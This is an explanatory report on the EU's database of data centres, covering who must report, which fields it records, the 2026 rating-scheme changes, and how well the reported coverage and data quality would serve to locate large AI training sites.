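# The EU database on data centres as a register of facilities, and whether it could identify large AI training sites

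## Data centres, AI training and what a register of facilities does

The European database on data centres is a register of the larger data centres in the European Union, kept by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Since September 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to report to it every year. They submit figures on energy and water use, along with the facility's name, owner and location. The database was created under energy law for an environmental purpose unrelated to AI training. But it lists large data centres with their owners, locations and power, which is roughly what people who want to track advanced AI development have been asking for. Whether they could use it depends on what the entries contain, who can read them, and whether an AI training site's figures differ from those of a bank's server hall.

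### Data centres, power and energy

A data centre is a building, part of a building or a group of buildings that houses servers, storage and network equipment, along with their power supply and cooling. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024; from here on, the 2024 Regulation) sets the rules for the database and distinguishes three business arrangements. An enterprise data centre serves only the company that operates it. In a colocation data centre, the operator sells space, power and cooling to customers who install and manage their own machines. In a co-hosting data centre, the operator also supplies the machines, and customers run their own applications on them. A company that trains an AI model may therefore own neither the building nor the chips inside it.

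People often confuse power and energy. Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity at a given moment, measured in kilowatts (kW), megawatts (MW, a thousand kilowatts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). Energy is the amount of electricity it uses over a period, calculated as power multiplied by hours. A data centre that draws a steady 1 MW uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) in an hour and 8,760 MWh in a year, which has 8,760 hours. A data centre at the 500 kW reporting threshold, with its equipment running at full power all year, would use 4,380 MWh for computing, not counting cooling.

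Operators report both installed IT power in kW (the summed nominal demand of the servers, storage and network equipment) and yearly energy in kWh to the European database. One figure can't substitute for the other, because hardly any data centre runs at full load all year. A site with 20 MW of equipment at half load uses as much energy in a year as a site with 10 MW at full load, but it could do twice as much computing at once if its operator chose to.

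The European Commission, drawing on the International Energy Agency, estimates that the world's data centres use about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity a year (a terawatt-hour is a million MWh), or 1.5% of all electricity use. This is projected to reach 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, with most of the growth coming from computing on specialised chips, mainly for AI. EU data centres used 68 terawatt-hours in 2024 and are projected to use 114 in 2030, according to *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole* (Mereu, 2026). The 2024 figure is equivalent to an average draw of a little under 8 GW.

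### Accelerators, training and inference

The central processor in an ordinary server is good at working through varied instructions quickly, a few at a time. AI models need enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, most of which can be done at the same time. An accelerator is a chip built for that parallel arithmetic. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which was first made to draw video-game images.

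The glossary of *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a paper on how countries could check each other's compliance with AI rules, sets out how the hardware fits together. A chip such as NVIDIA's H100 sits on a circuit board with its memory. Several boards go into a server, racks of servers with their support equipment form a cluster, and an AI data centre is a facility that hosts such clusters. (The paper reserves the word "accelerator" for the whole board. Common usage is looser and covers the chip.)

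The clusters do two broad kinds of work, one of which is training. A model is a very large set of numbers called parameters, and training sets their values. The program feeds the model a batch of data, compares its output with the desired output, calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, with a new batch each time. For the largest models, thousands of accelerators share the work and must keep exchanging results, so they need very fast links between them. A training run can last weeks or months.

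Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users' requests, while its parameters stay fixed. Each request occupies a few chips for a short time, and a company can spread the requests over many sites.

Training is hard to identify from outside because the same accelerators can both train and run AI models, and an operator can switch them between the two. The glossary's definition of an AI chip covers both development and deployment. Even a register that reliably marked every AI data centre in Europe would therefore not show which of them train models.

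### Training compute and the AI Act's threshold

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second.

An example makes the difference concrete. Suppose an accelerator manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the work needs

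10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ accelerator-seconds,

or about 290,000 accelerator-days. Ten thousand accelerators would finish in 29 days. One thousand would need more than nine months. The total says nothing about the size of the building unless the duration is known too.

The 10²⁵ figure comes from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act has a category for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning broadly capable models whose failures or misuse could do large-scale damage. According to the European Commission's official online text of *Article 51*, a model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has an equivalent impact. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This number is a proxy for capability. The European Commission's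 *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes it as an initial threshold meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies. Developers can contest the presumption, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

The total includes more than the word "training" suggests. A recital of the Act (an explanatory paragraph before the binding articles), reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Pre-training is the long first run on general data, and fine-tuning is later adjustment for particular behaviour. Synthetic data is material that a model produces for another model to learn from. To generate it, a developer runs an existing model, so the hardware is doing inference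 even though the operations legally count as training compute. Someone watching a building would have only the physical distinction between training and inference to go by, and it doesn't match the legal one.

The model's provider, normally the company that develops it, must notify the AI Office, the Commission's unit for general-purpose AI. Another recital, also in the copy by Hannes Snellman, gives the provider two weeks from when the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. Providers can realistically give notice before training ends because they allocate the computing resources well in advance.

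The duty to notify under this procedure depends on the model, not the building where it is trained. A landlord whose tenant trains a model with ten times the threshold does not have to notify the AI Office for that reason. A provider that splits one training run between three sites still has one model to notify. If a site trains fifty models of 10²⁴ FLOP each, it has hosted five times the threshold in total, but no single model comes near it. The EU's database of data centres is separate, with no automatic link to the information collected about models.

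### The case for locating AI facilities, and the doubts

The usual argument for recording where data centres are is that AI chips are harder to copy and hide than data or algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a paper on how states could enforce limits on AI, points out that the chips are highly specialised, their supply chain is concentrated, and a government can deny access to them. It is often necessary to find the chips before checking anything else about them, such as whether somebody is using them for dangerous work.

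The paper then argues by elimination that if a government can account for nearly all AI chips and verify that they are doing something harmless, it can be confident that no covert, dangerous development is under way. This argument depends heavily on how complete the accounting is. If a country has a million accelerators and its register accounts for 95% of them, the missing 50,000 could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about six days at the speed assumed above.

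A register is also more useful when inspectors can compare it with other records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a worldwide registry in which chip makers and suppliers would report production volumes, specifications and sales. Inspectors would check those entries against factory logs, customs papers, purchase data from large cloud companies and records held at facilities. A list of data centres would add the sites that receive the chips. If a supplier shipped 20,000 accelerators to an operator whose sites have room for only 5,000, an inspector would have reason to ask where the rest went.

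The United States briefly tried something similar. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to make companies report large computing clusters, including their location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Governments also have more ordinary reasons to track large data centres, which need a grid connection and often a lot of water, so planners want to know about them early.

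Some of the doubts come from the same literature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* acknowledges that the hardware suitable for AI development could change, which would leave inspectors checking the wrong machines. It also raises the possibility of strong on-chip mechanisms, or controls built into chips, that would let governments regulate how chips are used without knowing where they are. Both points concern future hardware, so they are stronger arguments against building an elaborate permanent system than against keeping a list now.

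A harder objection, to my mind's eye of the AI Act's design, is redundancy.

The AI Office already learns about the largest models from their providers, so knowing where an honest provider's site is adds little. A dishonest provider that hides a model might also leave its site off the register, but buildings are harder to conceal than training runs. A 100 MW site needs a grid connection, building permits and suppliers, all of which leave records. Those records can reveal a missing site only if someone compares them with the register.

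A precise public list of the sites where companies train their most valuable models would also be a security risk, because it would interest thieves and saboteurs. This is a reason to restrict access to the list, but a weaker reason for a government not to keep one.

### Six tests of a register

How good a register has to be depends on its use. For example, an inspector enforcing an international agreement needs a count of accelerators, which a grid planner does not need. Six properties matter for identifying large AI training sites.

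1. Coverage is the share of the facilities in scope that actually appear. Computing power is a better measure here than the number of buildings. A register that lacks two hundred small server halls may still be useful for AI, while one that lacks the three largest clusters is close to useless.
2. Identity means knowing who stands behind an entry. At an AI site the owner of the building, its operator, the owner of the accelerators and the developer who trains on them can be four different companies. The 2024 Regulation asks for the owner and the operator of the data centre.
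3. Location has to be precise enough for someone to find the building. The name of a municipality narrows the search. An address or a set of coordinates ends it, and allows a comparison with satellite images or planning files.
4. Capability is what the facility can compute. The number and type of accelerators, and the links between them, would answer this directly. Electrical power is a rough substitute, because a megawatt of storage equipment and a megawatt of GPUs look the same on a meter.
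5. Timeliness is the delay between a change on the ground and its appearance in the register. Large buildings take long enough to build that yearly reports can more or less keep up with them. Training runs are another matter: the 29-day run in the example above could start and finish a dozen times between two annual reports.
6. Access concerns who may read individual entries. A file that only one ministry can open may be enough for that ministry's inspectors, but it does nothing for a researcher or a neighbouring government.

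### The Energy Efficiency Directive

The European database was set up under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, Directive (EU) 2023/1791, which sets EU energy-efficiency targets and common measures for reaching them. A directive requires member states to legislate, and this one also lets the Commission set the details for data centres through delegated acts, which are secondary laws made within the directive's limits. The first such act was the 2024 Regulation. Its recitals list what the Commission wants to assess in a data centre: energy efficiency, the share of renewable energy, reuse of waste heat, the effectiveness of cooling and water use. The second is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), or 2026 Regulation. It adds a rating scheme and an electronic sustainability label for each reporting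 data centre, subject to two months of scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Mereu gives 2027 for the first labels, and the July 2026 draft summarised in Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) had set the date at 15 August 2027. Minimum performance standards would come later, and the Commission plans to propose them in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

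| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 September 2023 | The Parliament and the Council sign the Energy Efficiency Directive |
| 14 March 2024 | The Commission adopts the 2024 Regulation |
| 15 September 2024 | First reports to the European database fall due |
| 15 May 2025 | Second reports fall due, with a yearly deadline from then on |
| 21 September 2026 | The Commission publishes the 2026 Regulation with the rating scheme |
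| 2027 | First labels fall due |

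## Who must report and what goes into the database

Article 12 of the Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make the owners and operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power publish certain facts about each one every year, except information protected by trade-secret or confidentiality law. These facts, listed in Annex VII, include the data centre's name, owner, operator, start date and municipality; its floor area, installed power and data traffic; and its performance on energy, water, temperature, waste heat and renewables. Article 12 also requires the Commission to set up the European database, where the public can see only aggregated data.

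Annex VII is short and leaves most practical questions open, such as where on the power line to put the meter. The European Commission answered many of them in the 2024 Regulation, which also made operators responsible for reporting. An owner who leases a building to an operator appears in the record but does not file a report.

### Which sites are in scope

Nominal demand is the power equipment should draw according to its specification, so installed IT power is added up from specifications rather than metered. It excludes cooling, so a site with 450 kW of servers and 150 kW of cooling can draw 600 kW from the grid and still fall below the threshold.

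The 500 kW threshold is low for AI training. If each accelerator, with its share of the server around it, needs 1.25 kW, then 500 kW can power 400 accelerators. At the training speed assumed earlier (4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each), they would need about two years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Faster chips would shorten that, and a developer could in principle spread a run over several small sites, but a single site below the threshold is poorly suited to training a very large model.

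Operators that can't work out their installed IT power may report the rated figure instead, which is the largest IT load that the site's power distribution and cooling can support. They must indicate which of the two they used. The figures can differ widely. For example, a new hall built for 20 MW that holds 8 MW of servers has an installed IT power of 8 MW but a rated IT power of 20 MW. Colocation operators are probably the most likely to need the substitute, since they know their own power and cooling equipment better than they know their customers' machines.

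According to the recitals of the 2024 Regulation, a data centre may be one structure or a group of structures, and it gets one record either way. Data centres at different physical locations need separate records, even within the same country. On a campus, which is a facility that houses more than one data centre, the operator of each data centre must file a separate record for it.

It is hard to tell a group of structures from a campus, however, and the regulation contains no test of distance, wiring or size for doing so. Five neighbouring 20 MW halls run by one company would make one 100 MW record as a group of structures, but five 20 MW records as a campus. If the accelerators in all five halls were training the same model, anyone reading the five records separately would miss the size of the cluster. An official with access to all five could add them up, because they would share an operator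 and a location code. The choice can also determine whether a small site has to report at all. Three 400 kW buildings on one plot must report if they count as a single 1.2 MW data centre, but not if they count as three data centres.

The campus rule also appears in the recitals, which help courts and officials interpret a regulation but don't create duties by themselves. The binding articles refer only to "the data centre they operate".

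### Operators, owners and tenants

In each record, the operator classifies the site as enterprise, colocation or co-hosting, according to its main business. If a colocation site also offers co-hosting, or the other way round, the operator must report that too, but does not have to report how much of the site each business takes up.

The type largely determines whether an AI developer's name gets into the database. The table sets out four common arrangements.

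| Arrangement | Who files the report | Who owns the accelerators | Is the AI developer named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs its own data centre (enterprise) | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| The developer installs its machines in a colocation data centre | The colocation operator | The developer | No |
| The developer rents machines in a co-hosting data centre | The co-hosting operator | Usually the operator | No |
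| A cloud company installs machines in a colocation data centre and rents them to the developer | The colocation operator | The cloud company | No, and neither is the cloud company |

The operator of a colocation site files the report. The form has fields for the data centre's owner and operator but none for customers, so a building filled by a single tenant gets the same kind of entry as one with two hundred tenants.

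The operator needs some help from those tenants, chiefly for the figures on servers and storage, because the tenants own the machines. Article 3 of the 2024 Regulation allows the operator to collect these figures through "an anonymous internal reporting mechanism". Tenants can then submit their figures without giving their names, and the operator passes on a total.

The recitals give no reason for leaving tenants out, but the omission fits the law's environmental purpose. An energy official who wants to know how much electricity a building uses for cooling needs figures for the building, regardless of who owns the servers. Customer lists are also commercially sensitive. The omission is still a serious gap for anyone trying to find AI training sites, because an AI developer that rents its computing does not appear in the record, however much of the site it occupies.

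### From the operator to the Commission

Reports are due by 15 May each year and cover the previous calendar year. If a member state has a national reporting scheme, operators must report to the European database through it. Otherwise, they report to the database directly. The database has both a web interface and a programming interface, so a company with many sites doesn't have to enter each record by hand. The European Commission provides operators with a user manual, a reporter guide and a list of national contact points.

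Operators must also keep a record of their measurement points and devices for at least ten years, which would help anyone who later wanted to check where a reported figure came from.

A data centre that opens in January 2026 must first report by 15 May 2027, some sixteen months later, while one that opens in December 2026 has the same deadline about five months after opening. A new site's first report covers only the months in which it operated and states that period. Readers need the period to compare energy figures, because a 20 MW site that opened in October will have used about as much energy by the end of the year as a 5 MW site running since January.

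Growth during the year blurs the record in a different way. When installed IT power changes, the operator reports a weighted average. The 2024 Regulation doesn't spell out the weights, but time is the natural choice. A site that doubles from 10 MW to 20 MW on 1 July would then report about 15 MW, a size it never had. Server and storage capacity, by contrast, are snapshots taken on 31 December. (The text has "31 December of the reporting year", which can't be literally right, because elsewhere the reporting year is the year in which the report falls due, and its deadline is in May. It must mean the year that the report covers.)

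In the first reporting period, operators could leave out the energy, water, waste heat, temperature and renewables figures if they explained the technical reasons for doing so. This exemption did not cover installed IT power or floor area. For the first two periods, colocation operators who couldn't gather full data on servers and storage could give partial figures, with an estimate of the share of the computer room floor that the figures covered. Both concessions had lapsed by the May 2026 reports.

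### The fields, group by group

The operator enters the data centre's name, the names and contact details of its owner and operator, its type, and the year and month when it began providing IT services. The операtor gives the location as a Local Administrative Unit code, which identifies a municipality or similar area on a list kept by Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. There is no field for a street address or coordinates. The operator also describes the backup arrangements for power and cooling in a standard shorthand. For a site that needs N cooling units to run normally, "N+1" means one spare unit and "2N" means a complete second set.

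Operators report installed IT power in kilowatts and two floor areas, one for the whole data centre and one for the computer rooms alone. If the data centre occupies part of an office block, the operator counts only the computer rooms and the space for the equipment that serves them, including a proportionate share of any plant that also serves the offices.

**Energy.** The operator reports the total energy that enters the site over the year, including fuel and energy used for cooling, measured where the supply comes in. It reports energy from backup generators separately. It measures IT energy at the uninterruptible power supplies, the battery-backed units that keep servers running when the grid fails. A site without them can measure at the units that distribute power to the racks. The operator also reports whether the site helps to stabilise the grid, for instance by shifting demand away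 from peak hours, and how much battery capacity it offers to the grid.

**Water.** The two figures, both in cubic metres, are all the water that enters the site for the data centre's purposes and the part of it that is drinking water.

Operators can count waste heat as reused only if it leaves the data centre and replaces energy that somebody else would otherwise have needed. Heat that they recycle to help cool the site doesn't qualify. Operators also report the average temperature of the waste heat, the average temperature setting for the air going into the machines, the types of refrigerant in the cooling equipment, and the local number of cooling degree days. These measure how hot the year was, so analysts can use them to allow for differences in climate between places such as Seville and Luleå.

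The reported total for renewable energy is the sum of on-site generation, power purchase agreements and guarantees of origin. Power purchase agreements are contracts to buy electricity from particular producers. Guarantees of origin are certificates that a given amount of renewable electricity went into the grid, and a buyer can purchase them separately from the electricity itself. A site can therefore report a high renewable share while drawing its electricity from whatever plants are running nearby.

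**Server and storage capacity.** For storage, the operator adds up the raw capacity of the drives in petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). For servers, the operator adds up their scores on SERT, a standard benchmark of server performance and efficiency. If a server's exact configuration has no declared score, the operator may take one from several other sources, including a table organised by the part number of the central processor, which is a poor fit for a machine that does most of its work on accelerators.

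Both capacity figures can also be incomplete. Operators need only count equipment installed since the 2024 Regulation came into force in June 2024. An operator that filled a hall with equipment in 2023 may leave it out, provided it estimates what share of the computer room floor its figure covers. Colocation operators may extrapolate from data on 90% of the new equipment, measured by power.

The last four fields, on data traffic, cover the bandwidth of the site's connections in each direction and the amount of data that passed through them during the year. Operators can use their own measurements or take figures from customers or telecommunications companies.

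Nearly all of this information concerns the building and its supplies. The server, storage and traffic fields come closest to recording what the machines do, but they omit the number and type of accelerators at a site and how they are linked.

### Four ratios

The operator submits quantities, and the database turns them into four indicators. The formulas are in Annex III of the 2024 Regulation:

- power usage effectiveness: PUE = total energy ÷ IT energy
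- water usage effectiveness: WUE = total water input ÷ IT energy
- energy reuse factor: ERF = reused waste heat ÷ total energy
- renewable energy factor: REF = total renewable energy ÷ total energy

A PUE of 1 would mean that all the energy reached the IT equipment and none went to cooling, lighting or losses in the power supply. Lower values are better for PUE and WUE, and higher values are better for ERF and REF.

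As an example, suppose a data centre operated for all of 2025 and reported the following figures in May 2026.

| Field | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Installed IT power | 20 MW |
| Computer room floor area | 4,000 m² |
| IT energy | 122,640 MWh |
| Total energy | 147,168 MWh |
| Total water input | 49,056 m³ |

(The form itself takes power in kW and energy in kWh, so the operator would enter 20,000 and 122,640,000 for the first and third rows.)

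The energy ratio is

PUE = 147,168 ÷ 122,640 = 1.2.

Cooling and other overheads used 24,528 MWh over the year, or 2 units for every 10 that went to the computers. The memorandum accompanying the European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… of XXX supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) puts the estimated European average PUE at 1.6 and treats 1.2 as an average that the best available technology could achieve. At a PUE of 1.6, the same computers would have needed 196,224 MWh in all. Cutting that to 147,168 MWh saves 25%, which matches the figure in the memorandum.

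For water,

WUE = 49,056 m³ ÷ 122,640 MWh = 0.4 m³ per MWh.

This is also 0.4 litres per kWh, because a cubic metre is a thousand litres and a megawatt-hour is a thousand kilowatt-hours. The total would fill roughly twenty Olympic swimming pools.

If the site also piped 14,717 MWh of heat to a nearby district heating network, its energy reuse factor (ERF) would be 14,717 ÷ 147,168, or 0.1. If it generated 3,584 MWh from its own solar panels, bought 20,000 MWh under power purchase agreements and covered another 50,000 MWh with guarantees of origin, its renewable total would be 73,584 MWh. Its renewable energy factor (REF) would then be 73,584 ÷ 147,168, or 0.5.

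The ratios measure how efficiently the site supports its machines, not whether the machines do anything useful. An idle server adds to IT energy just as a busy one does. If the operator switched off its idle servers, total energy would fall, but the PUE could well get worse, because some of the cooling and power losses would stay the same while IT energy shrank. Either a bank or an AI developer could have filed the invented record.

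### What changes in 2026

The 2026 Regulation changes both who can report and what they report. The European Commission's *Rating scheme for data centres in the EU* (2026), a notice of 27 March, opened a four-week consultation on a draft. The Commission revised the draft in July and published the final text on 21 September. Several provisions changed between March and July, so details in either draft may differ from the final text. The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026) reported on 21 September that the text could not enter into force before the scrutiny period ended. The 2024 fields apply until the new text enters into force.

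The mandatory threshold stays at 500 kW. According to Linklaters, smaller data centres could report voluntarily under the July draft, as could those still being designed or built. In the March version, the operator of an unfinished site would enter "DESIGN" in place of a start date. These entries could help identify large AI sites early, but only if their operators choose to report. Operators who want a good rating to show to lenders or public buyers have a reason to do so, while a company that would prefer not to disclose its next cluster can wait until the first compulsory report.

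The July draft exempts data centres that operate exclusively for defence or civil protection, according to Agence Europe's *Sustainability of data centres* (2026). Article 12(2) of the directive already has an exemption in similar terms. A cluster that an army keeps for its own models is therefore exempt, but a commercial cloud site with a defence ministry among its customers still has to report. Exempt sites file nothing, so nobody can work out from the database how many there are or how large they might be.

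The March draft makes the location field less precise. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) replaces the local area code with the code for a NUTS3 region, which is the finest level of the EU's system of statistical regions but is usually much broader than a municipality. The loss of precision varies by country. Frankfurt, one of Europe's largest data centre hubs, is a NUTS3 region by itself, so the new code would locate a facility there about as precisely as the old one. In France, the NUTS3 regions are the *départements*, which typically contain several hundred municipalities each.

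The memorandum with the March draft includes location among several definitions that the Commission revised to suit the label. The label will show the location publicly, which may be why the Commission wanted a broader area. But the draft changes the reported field itself, so officials with access to the confidential record would also lose the municipality, unless they had it from a national scheme or another source.

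The March draft also deletes all four data traffic fields. The label doesn't use them, and the European Commission says they caused difficulties for parts of the industry and could have made it harder for operators to get a label. Removing them makes sense for a rating of energy and water use, but it also removes some of the few figures on how a site exchanges data with the outside world.

Both changes seem inconsistent with the directive, because Annex VII still lists the municipality and the annual data traffic among the facts that operators must publish. The Commission cannot change that list by changing the fields of the database. On the face of it, national law could require an operator to publish a fact that the European database no longer collects.

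The March draft also replaces drinking water with freshwater, and uses freshwater instead of total water in the WUE formula. A site cooled with seawater would then have a much lower WUE than under the 2024 formula. But Linklaters' summary of the July draft gives the formula with total water input, so this may have changed again. The March draft also seems to get the units wrong. It divides cubic metres by kilowatt-hours, which gives 0.0004 instead of 0.4 for the invented record. Since the best class covers values up to 0.1, practically every data centre in Europe would fall into it.

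The July draft also moves the measurement of IT energy to the rack, closer to the machines. This would raise PUE values, because a meter at the rack no longer counts the energy lost on the way there, so measured IT energy falls while total energy stays the same. Linklaters expect the change to improve PUE values, which is the opposite if "improve" means "lower". If those losses were 1% in the invented record, its PUE would rise from 1.2 to about 1.21. The site would then look less efficient than the year before, even though its efficiency had not changed.

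A less prominent change in the March annexes could matter more for large AI sites. It replaces the separate line for backup generators with one for all on-site, non-renewable generation, including during normal operation. Some developers of large data centres install gas turbines because they can't get a big enough grid connection in time. Under the 2024 wording, operators include the energy from a permanent gas plant only in the site's total, but under the European Commission's revised wording they would have to report it separately.

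The Commission changed its approach to renewables. In March it wanted guarantees of origin to match a data centre's consumption in 15-minute periods where such certificates were available, and to come from the same electricity market zone and from plants no more than ten years old. By July the basic indicator had no time-matching and accepted certificates from interconnected zones. The July version also had a stricter indicator for new capacity and separate indicators for nuclear power.

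The March draft leaves the server and storage fields unchanged, including the benchmark and the allowance for leaving out older machines. The Commission has to review the scheme by the end of 2028. According to Linklaters, the additions it may consider then include indicators of IT equipment performance.

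## How many data centres report, and how good the data are

In the first reporting round, which covered 2023, operators reported on 770 data centres, about 35% of the number thought to exist in the EU. Both figures come from *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a technical report that the consultancy EY, the Austrian Institute of Technology and the Borderstep Institute wrote for the European Commission. It uses data received by 20 June 2025, nine months after the deadline, when late reports were still coming in.

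The 770 sites had 3,739 MW of installed IT power between them. Over the year they used 14,088 GWh of energy and 6.2 million cubic metres of water. The table shows the seven member states with the most data centres.

| Member state | Estimated data centres | Reporting | Share | Installed IT power (MW) | Energy (GWh) | Water (thousand m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 947 | 4,609 | 1,841 |
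| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 1,311 | 2,417 | 399 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 103 | 575 | 1,356 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 92 | 350 | 78 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 101 | 604 | 215 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 316 | 1,412 | 627 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 114 | 636 | 51 |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% | 3,739 | 14,088 | 6,223 |

Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia contributed no usable data. Estonia sent ranges instead of numbers for three sites. The consultants expected 173 data centres in these six countries, a small share of the 1,429 missing across the EU. Italy, France, Spain and Germany together were missing 530, even though Germany had the best reporting rate of any large member state.

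### What the 35% measures

Many accounts put the share of data centres that reported at 36%. *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) gives that figure, as does the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*, which attributes it to the technical report. In the final version of that report, the share is 770 of 2,199, or 35.0%. The 36% may come from an earlier draft with a slightly lower total. One passage in the final version still says that Germany, the Netherlands and Ireland have 35.6% of the EU's data centres, although the report's table gives 35.1%. A total of about 2,166 would give 35.6% for those three countries and a reporting share that rounds to 36%.

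Schmidt and Joyner wrote in April 2026 that around 770 sites had reported "so far", but that count covers only the first round. The installed IT power reported in that round totalled 3.7 GW. A figure of 6.4 GW is also in circulation, but even if it is right for a later round, it doesn't apply to these 770 sites.

The expected number of data centres is less reliable than the number that reported. The consultants' main source was Data Center Map, an online directory in which operators voluntarily list their sites. It mostly covers companies that sell colocation, cloud and connectivity services, so a bank's private server hall may well be missing. The consultants added what they could from national associations and other sources, but no member state could supply a full count of its data centres.

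They also could not separate the sites above 500 kW from the rest, so the 2,199 include an unknown number of small sites that have no duty to report. The 770 sites that reported also include small ones, partly because German law requires reports from 300 kW upwards and partly because some operators volunteered. The report counts 608 reporting sites above 500 kW, which is 28% of 2,199, though its size breakdown adds up to 597. The true compliance rate could be higher than 35% if many of the sites that did not report are too small to have to, or lower if many large private sites never appeared in the directory.

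The directory has also grown. In August 2026, Eunews (2026) reported that it listed almost 2,800 data centres in the EU, including 562 in Germany and 418 in France. Some of the increase must be new buildings, but the count for France rose from 264 to 418, probably too quickly for construction alone to explain.

### The second and third rounds

Reports for 2024 were due in May 2025. The Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centres, says in *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) that worries about confidentiality compromised that round. It adds that the Netherlands was the first member state to publish its figures and published them more openly than any other, which exposed persistent problems with data quality.

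The third round of reporting, covering 2025, was due in May 2026. The European Commission publishes aggregated figures on an online dashboard, but they appear slowly. In September 2026 the Uptime Institute was still discussing the release of the 2024 data. By then, an accelerator cluster that opened in early 2025 would have been running for well over a year without being counted in any of the totals under discussion. Outsiders can still examine the first round most closely, because of the technical report.

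### Reported power and energy against the EU total

Power and energy measure coverage better than a count of buildings. The European Data Centre Association, an industry body, put Europe's IT power capacity at 10,539 MW in 2023, according to Enlit World's *Europe's data centres industry on brink of unprecedented expansion*. The database's 3,739 MW is 35% of that. If the association's "Europe" includes countries outside the EU, the EU share would be higher. The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) gives 12 GW for the EU in 2025, which would make the share 31%, but the 2025 figure includes two more years of construction.

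Coverage looks worse when measured by energy. The industry chart *EED Aligned Data Centre Footprint EU-27 countries, 2024* uses the directive's definitions and puts the consumption of all EU data centres in 2024 at 57.9 TWh. Mereu's figure for the same year is 68 TWh. The 14.1 TWh that operators reported for 2023 is 24% of the chart's total and 21% of Mereu's. If consumption was a tenth lower in 2023, the shares rise to 27% and 23%.

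Estimates of the EU's total data centre capacity are uncertain. Data Center Map's own figure, which Eunews also reported, is 50.5 GW, four times the figure in The Irish Times. According to Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data*, Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, which helped produce the technical report, said the first round of reporting gave no clear picture of energy consumption because data were often missing or poor.

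The power share may exceed the energy share partly because operators overstated their installed IT power. One check is the load factor, which is the IT energy used in a year divided by the energy the installed equipment would use at full power all year. At the average PUE of 1.36, about 10,360 GWh of the reported 14,088 GWh was IT energy. Equipment with a nominal demand of 3,739 MW could have used 32,750 GWh, so the load factor is 32%.

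Most of the oddity comes from the French data. French operators reported more installed IT power than German operators, but well under half as many sites and about half as much energy use. The same calculation gives a load factor of 40% for Germany and 14% for France. For the EU without France, it gives about 41%.

French data centres may really have been that empty in 2023, or some may have opened late in the year. But operators may also have entered rated IT power, which is allowed as a substitute for the installed figure. The list of priority fields that the consultants worked from omits the flag for this substitution, and their report gives one total without separating the two kinds of figure. Readers therefore can't tell how much of France's 1,311 MW is installed computers and how much is spare capacity.

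### Missing fields and implausible values

Most operators who reported filled in most of the form. The European Commission's consultants found usable entries for installed IT power in 94% of cases, IT energy in 96%, water in 91% and the temperature of waste heat in 73%. To count as usable, an entry only had to be filled in and, where zero makes no sense, not be zero.

In the Netherlands, 31 of the 85 reporting sites gave no usable figure for installed IT power, so they don't appear in any size category. Missing fields can also make a country's totals inconsistent. Greek operators reported 1.78 MW of installed IT power and 36.9 GWh of energy use, but equipment of that size could use only 15.6 GWh in a year, or about 25 GWh with cooling at the Greek average PUE. This is probably because two of the six Greek sites reported their energy use but not their power.

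Some of the wrong values are very large. The report's summary table gives an average installed IT power of 17,075 kW per site, but the total of 3,739 MW divided by the 770 sites is less than 5 MW each. The median is 1.3 MW. The report doesn't reconcile the two averages, though it lists confusion over units among the likely causes of error. One operator entering the power of an 8 or 9 MW site in watts instead of kilowatts would be enough to produce the whole difference.

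The consultants concluded that around 80% of the data were accurate and reliable, and Schmidt and Joyner repeated the figure. It is based on four tests of whether a site's values fell within expected ranges for power per square metre, PUE, WUE and full-load hours. Full-load hours express the load factor as the number of hours a site would take to use its year's energy at full power. A year has 8,760 hours, so a higher result is impossible.

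The results are inconsistent. On full-load hours alone, 183 sites had potentially unreliable values, but the overall count of such sites is 151. If failing one test makes a site's data unreliable, the overall count must be at least 183, and at most 76% of sites can have passed every test. The table gives 76.8% as its overall result, while the "around 80%" figure seems to come from the count of 151.

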